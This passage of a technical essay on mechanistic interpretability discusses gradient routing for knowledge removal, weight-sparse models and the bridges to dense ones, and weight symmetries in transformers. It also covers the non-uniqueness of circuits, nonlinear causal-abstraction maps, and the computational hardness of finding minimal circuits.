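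Absorption seems to explain the low leakage. When Shilov and colleagues ran Spanish text through a trained model without masking, the gradients, relative to the size of the weights, were much stronger in the reserved part than elsewhere.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. At the same loss on other topics, the model did worse on biology than models trained with biology articles filtered out, presumably because articles on other subjects also contain biology. To check whether the knowledge was merely hidden, they trained the model on biology again. It needed 350 steps to do as well as a model that had never lost the knowledge. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science also needed 350 steps, but one whose knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 50. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge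 by about 5 or 6%.

Researchers can reserve certain weights for a topic, such as biology, during training and then delete those weights to see whether the model loses the topic. The evidence is unusually direct because they know beforehand which weights to delete, and they can retrain the model on the topic afterward to test whether other weights kept a copy. But deletion shows only that the model needs the reserved weights for biology, not how those weights produce a particular answer. They can't produce one alone, since a sentence about cells also needs grammar from the rest of the model. The method also covers only topics that someone chose before training.

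The experiments on Spanish and biology used small models and measured loss, not dangerous abilities. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applies the approach to much larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It puts the unwanted behaviour in an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be removed.

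### From special models to ordinary ones

Weight-sparse models need too much compute to replace ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it both more capable and easier to read, but as of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe it as a challenge to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

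Sparse models may therefore be most useful for understanding dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP block that translate each model's residual stream into the other's. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to one of the bridges and the other finishes.

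In a test with two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote to the one for a single quote, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon also worked, but less well.

These two cases suggest that the models represent some of the same things. They don't show which of the dense model's weights are responsible, because a bridge translates activations. The sparse model could also compute the next state differently from the dense model, as a transcoder can, although the bridges let it differ only within one block at a time.

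In the bracket circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another compares the average with a threshold to determine whether to close one list or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The dense models may well use a similar method, but a shared error is weaker evidence of that than finding the same connections in their weights would be.

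Even if a dense model computes the same things, it may arrange them quite differently. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each of its MLP blocks can be active at once. Its weights are dense, but its neurons are easy to describe. In a test of whether a description predicts when a neuron is active, its neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for those of a dense model with the same loss and 0.50 for guessing.

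When the researchers trained a smaller, dense MLP block to imitate one of these sparse blocks, each dense neuron became a mixture of about 150 sparse ones. If ordinary models are like this copy, a readable model could show what they compute without showing which individual weights to change. They may not be, because the copy had to fit an existing set of neurons into a smaller block, while an ordinary model develops its own neurons during training.

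The same model can be used to test transcoders against known units, which is rarely possible. Korznikov and colleagues gave a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The writing vectors of the real neurons and their closest transcoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's features. Learning to imitate the computation therefore recovered the real weights better than learning to copy its output, but the match was far from perfect, even in a model built to suit the method.

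We can learn the least about ordinary models from gradient routing. The reserved weights hold knowledge of biology because training put it there, and an ordinary model has no such region. But researchers could use a model with reserved weights to test the methods that search ordinary models, since a good method should at least find the weights where they put the knowledge.

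## Whether there is one correct map

Methods for finding the responsible weights disagree partly because they are imperfect, but some of the disagreement would remain even if researchers could measure everything. Different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, and one network can contain several circuits that all pass the usual tests.

### Different weights, same outputs

If one doubles the reading weights of a ReLU neuron and halves its writing weights, it adds the same vector to the residual stream as before:

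ReLU(x · 2r) × ½w = ReLU(x · r) × w

Any positive factor works in place of 2, so the size of a reading weight means little without the writing weights. Ablation scores don't have this problem, because a weight of zero stays zero after rescaling. Gradient × weight is also unaffected, because doubling the weight halves the gradient.

In a gated neuron, one can rescale the second reading vector and the writing vector in the same way, and here the factor can be negative. Reversing the sign of both vectors flips the sign of the neuron's activations without changing what the neuron adds. The "John" neuron in Llama promotes the name when its activation is negative, but that sign is therefore arbitrary. The neuron's number is arbitrary too, because, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out, reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the layer computes.

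Attention leaves more freedom. The score between two positions depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

(x(i) Q) · (x(j) K) = x(i) Q Kᵀ x(j)ᵀ

A change to the key matrix K can cancel the effect of multiplying the query matrix Q by any invertible matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this symmetry, a similar one for the value and output matrices, and how attention heads can be reordered without changing the output.

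Suppose an attention head has two dimensions, and a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give a score of 5. Rotating both by about 53 degrees turns them into (−1, 2) and (1, 3), and the score is still 5. Removing the weights that supply the query's first entry lowers the score to 2 in the original head but raises it to 6 in the rotated one. The two heads behave identically before ablation, so the ablation score of a single query weight depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

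Many current models use rotary position encoding, which restricts this choice. It groups the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), only rotations within each pair then leave the scores unchanged. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 64 free angles instead of 8,128. The rotation in the example still leaves the scores unchanged because it stays within one pair. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete list of these symmetries for standard transformers, including those with rotary encoding.

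The rotation of the whole residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described also survives RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, provided that one rotates every matrix connected to the stream, as *ARO* (2026) explains. What all these changes preserve are products of weights:

| Change that leaves the outputs the same | What stays fixed |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Each reading weight times each writing weight |
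| New coordinates for queries and keys | QKᵀ, or one such product per distance between tokens with rotary encoding |
| New coordinates for values and outputs | The product VO |
| Rotating the residual stream | Dot products between vectors that read from it or write to it |

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) reaches the same result for attention. VPD's formula for attention between parts consists entirely of such dot products, so it does not depend on the coordinates.

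Weight-sparse transformers are a partial exception. Rotating one would preserve its outputs but make its zero weights nonzero, so sparse training favours particular coordinates, in which single weights can be meaningful. This may be one reason Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe more single weights in sparse models than in dense ones.

These symmetries are a fairly mild problem, because we know exactly how to convert one set of weights into the other. Several answers within one fixed set of weights are harder to deal with.

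### Several circuits in one network

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues checked every possible explanation of small MLPs that they had trained on logical functions. They used two strategies, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes, and the other is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Both strategies gave many answers. Several circuits reproduced the same network without error, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with the size of the network.

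*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component 1 computes x₂, components 2 and 3 both compute x₁, components 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 always gives 0. The network combines all six with XOR. Components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the output is x₂.

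There are 64 ways to choose which components to keep. How many count as a circuit for x₂ depends on how small a circuit has to be:

| Requirement, in addition to the correct output on every input | Circuits |
|---|---|
| Removing some particular component breaks it | 16 |
| Removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
| Removing any group of components breaks it | 5 |
| No other circuit is smaller | 1 |

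The five circuits in the third row are component 1 alone and the pairs 2 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, and 3 and 5. No component belongs to all five circuits, yet removing any one of components 1 to 5 from the full network breaks it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, on the sentences about Mary and John. They searched for small sets of connections between components that could pick the right name with all other connections set to zero, and penalised any connection that an earlier search had used. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both picked the right name every time but had only 96 connections in common. Even without the penalty, of the 6,560 connections used in at least one of 20 searches from different random starts, 20 were used in all of them.

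The smallest circuit found has three connections and is right 86.7% of the time on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves its accuracy above 99%, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. An ablation study that removed one connection at a time would therefore have missed all three.

Chen and colleagues' results don't quite show what they conclude, that the different circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally. Removing the first large circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. Drori's circuits for a nonsense task also suggest that pruning can assemble mechanisms the model doesn't use.

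They also prove that such circuits must exist under mild assumptions. If each connection adds a certain amount to the score of the right name, a circuit works whenever its contributions add up to enough. Because forty contributions have about a trillion subsets, many quite different subsets will have almost the same total. A set of connections can therefore be sufficient by coincidence, which makes sufficiency a weak test.

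The answer also depends on how much of the output a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method several times on the same task. When circuits only had to score the right name above the wrong one, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair shared 34%.

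Makou and colleagues found more agreement. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, repeat sequences of common or rare words, and extracted 75 circuits for this task. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and confirmed that their tests could detect the difference. They required circuits to match the model's full predictions and replaced removed activations with values from similar text, which may be why they found a common core and Chen and colleagues did not.

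Some differences between circuits are more serious. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not interchangeable. Makou and colleagues also show that a common shortcut, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections, inflated circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

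Different sets of neurons can also change the same answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small models on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba before answering "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened mostly when the model had been less confident in its answer.

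Even a complete table of subsets depends on what "removing" a neuron means. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, so they seem to matter to the answer without carrying any information specific to it.

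### Matching a network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose someone thinks a model completes sentences containing two names by determining the order of the names and then choosing one. They find the part of the activations that they think stores the order, and replace it with its value from a sentence where the order is reversed. If they are right, the model should now choose the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the result the algorithm predicts.

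The order might not be stored in separate neurons, so researchers usually translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back. They normally require this translation, the alignment map, to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network, under five assumptions:

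- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the first two assumptions mean that a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, then compute the value of every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can return activations that produce whatever output the algorithm gives. The map itself then contains the algorithm, so we learn nothing about how the network works from a perfect match.

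The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and got near-perfect accuracy on the names task, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. With the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

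Some maps still fail, though. In a smaller network, the nonlinear maps reached only about 50% accuracy for one of three algorithms, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too simple. On the names task, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with new names, so it had at least partly memorised its training data.

Linear maps seem more trustworthy, because their accuracy rose along with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. *Parasite Features* (2026) later gave some reason for doubt by showing that even some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the grammatical number of a verb appeared to depend on the gender of the subject. But a false match doesn't show that the real variable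 is absent, since the model might represent it nonlinearly.

Finding weights poses a further problem because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under every corresponding intervention without that agreement showing where the network represents each variable. Locating each variable requires an additional assumption about which parts of the network belong to it.

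Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that a proposed explanation's faithfulness to a network is well defined. Even if they are right, there might not be a single correct explanation, since two could be equally faithful.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

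One way to choose among circuits is to take the smallest, which can be found by checking every subset of neurons. In Yavuz's experiment, this took 4,096 tests per question for 12 neurons. For 100 neurons, it would take about 10³⁰ tests per question.

A cleverer search probably can't avoid this in general. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search for a small sufficient circuit in an MLP are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The search remains hard for shallow networks and under several kinds of approximation. These results concern the worst case, so particular networks could be easier.

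Circuits that meet weaker requirements take much less work to find. Suppose we add components to an empty circuit in a fixed order. The empty circuit fails and the full network works, so at some point adding one component must turn failure into success. A binary search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit is sufficient and contains one component it can't do without, though it may also contain many it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues compare the number of tests required. For a million components, the binary search needs about 20. Making sure that every component is necessary can take about a trillion, and even then the circuit might still work if we removed two components together.

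Each test can also be more or less demanding. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the network on a continuous range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by less than a certain amount. Circuits that other methods had checked only on samples failed after tiny changes to the input. These experiments used image models. Such proofs also take far more work than running a few examples.

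### Choosing between maps

Adding criteria reduces the number of acceptable maps, but different criteria can favour different maps. In the toy network with six components, the simplest map contains only component 1. Bushnaq and colleagues require a map to be robust to every combination of removals, and this criterion selects components 1 to 5 because it counts both members of a cancelling pair. Each criterion yields exactly one map, and each map correctly describes something different. The smaller map gives the shortest account of what the network computes, while the larger one lists everything that can affect the output.

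Simplicity is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can find the smallest circuit in a large network. Robustness to removals rules out lookup tables and other invented explanations, but redundant pairs and the toy network with 100 functions show that it doesn't always leave one answer. Another kind of robustness is stability when the examples change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping examples for equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially, and proposes guarantees against this. Stability seems worth requiring, but a method can be stable just because it always makes the same arbitrary choice, as an autoencoder with a fixed random seed would.

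Testing predictions on new inputs is a good way to detect false explanations. It exposed the nonlinear maps that had memorised names, and Olah's false transcoder feature also fails when the input changes slightly. But it can't distinguish between the circuits that Makou and colleagues found, because each worked on the others' inputs.

Successful edits are the weakest of these criteria for choosing a single map, because an edit shows that a map is useful for control, and several maps can be useful for that. Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost any layer, and Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change an answer.

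An alternative is to accept several maps and use each for the purpose it suits. Adolfi and colleagues list the uses of different kinds of circuits. For example, a small sufficient circuit gives a short explanation, and a necessary circuit identifies the neurons that every minimal circuit for the behaviour shares. Erasing knowledge requires a set of components whose removal disables every circuit that could produce the behaviour. In the six-component network, deleting component 1 breaks the output, but deleting 2 and 4 as well restores it, because 3 and 5 can then compute x₂ together. To erase the ability permanently, one would need to delete components 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 4 and 5.

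Accepting several maps makes sense only if researchers check how the maps are related. Makou and colleagues do this for circuits with transfer tests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares circuits through simplified representations of their layers, so it doesn't need to find a unique circuit first. If two maps make different predictions, as those in *Explanation Multiplicity* might, an experiment should be able to show that at least one of them is wrong.

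Researchers could also give up on a complete map and ask narrower questions. "Which weights are responsible for this answer?" may have many answers, but "how much does the probability of 'Paris' fall if we set these weights to zero?" has exactly one, as does the same question with a different replacement value. The number of steps in Shilov and colleagues' retraining test is another such measurement. The results on non-uniqueness don't affect these measurements, and most of them take little compute. But researchers have to know what to ask, and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour usually doesn't, which is when a complete map would be most useful.
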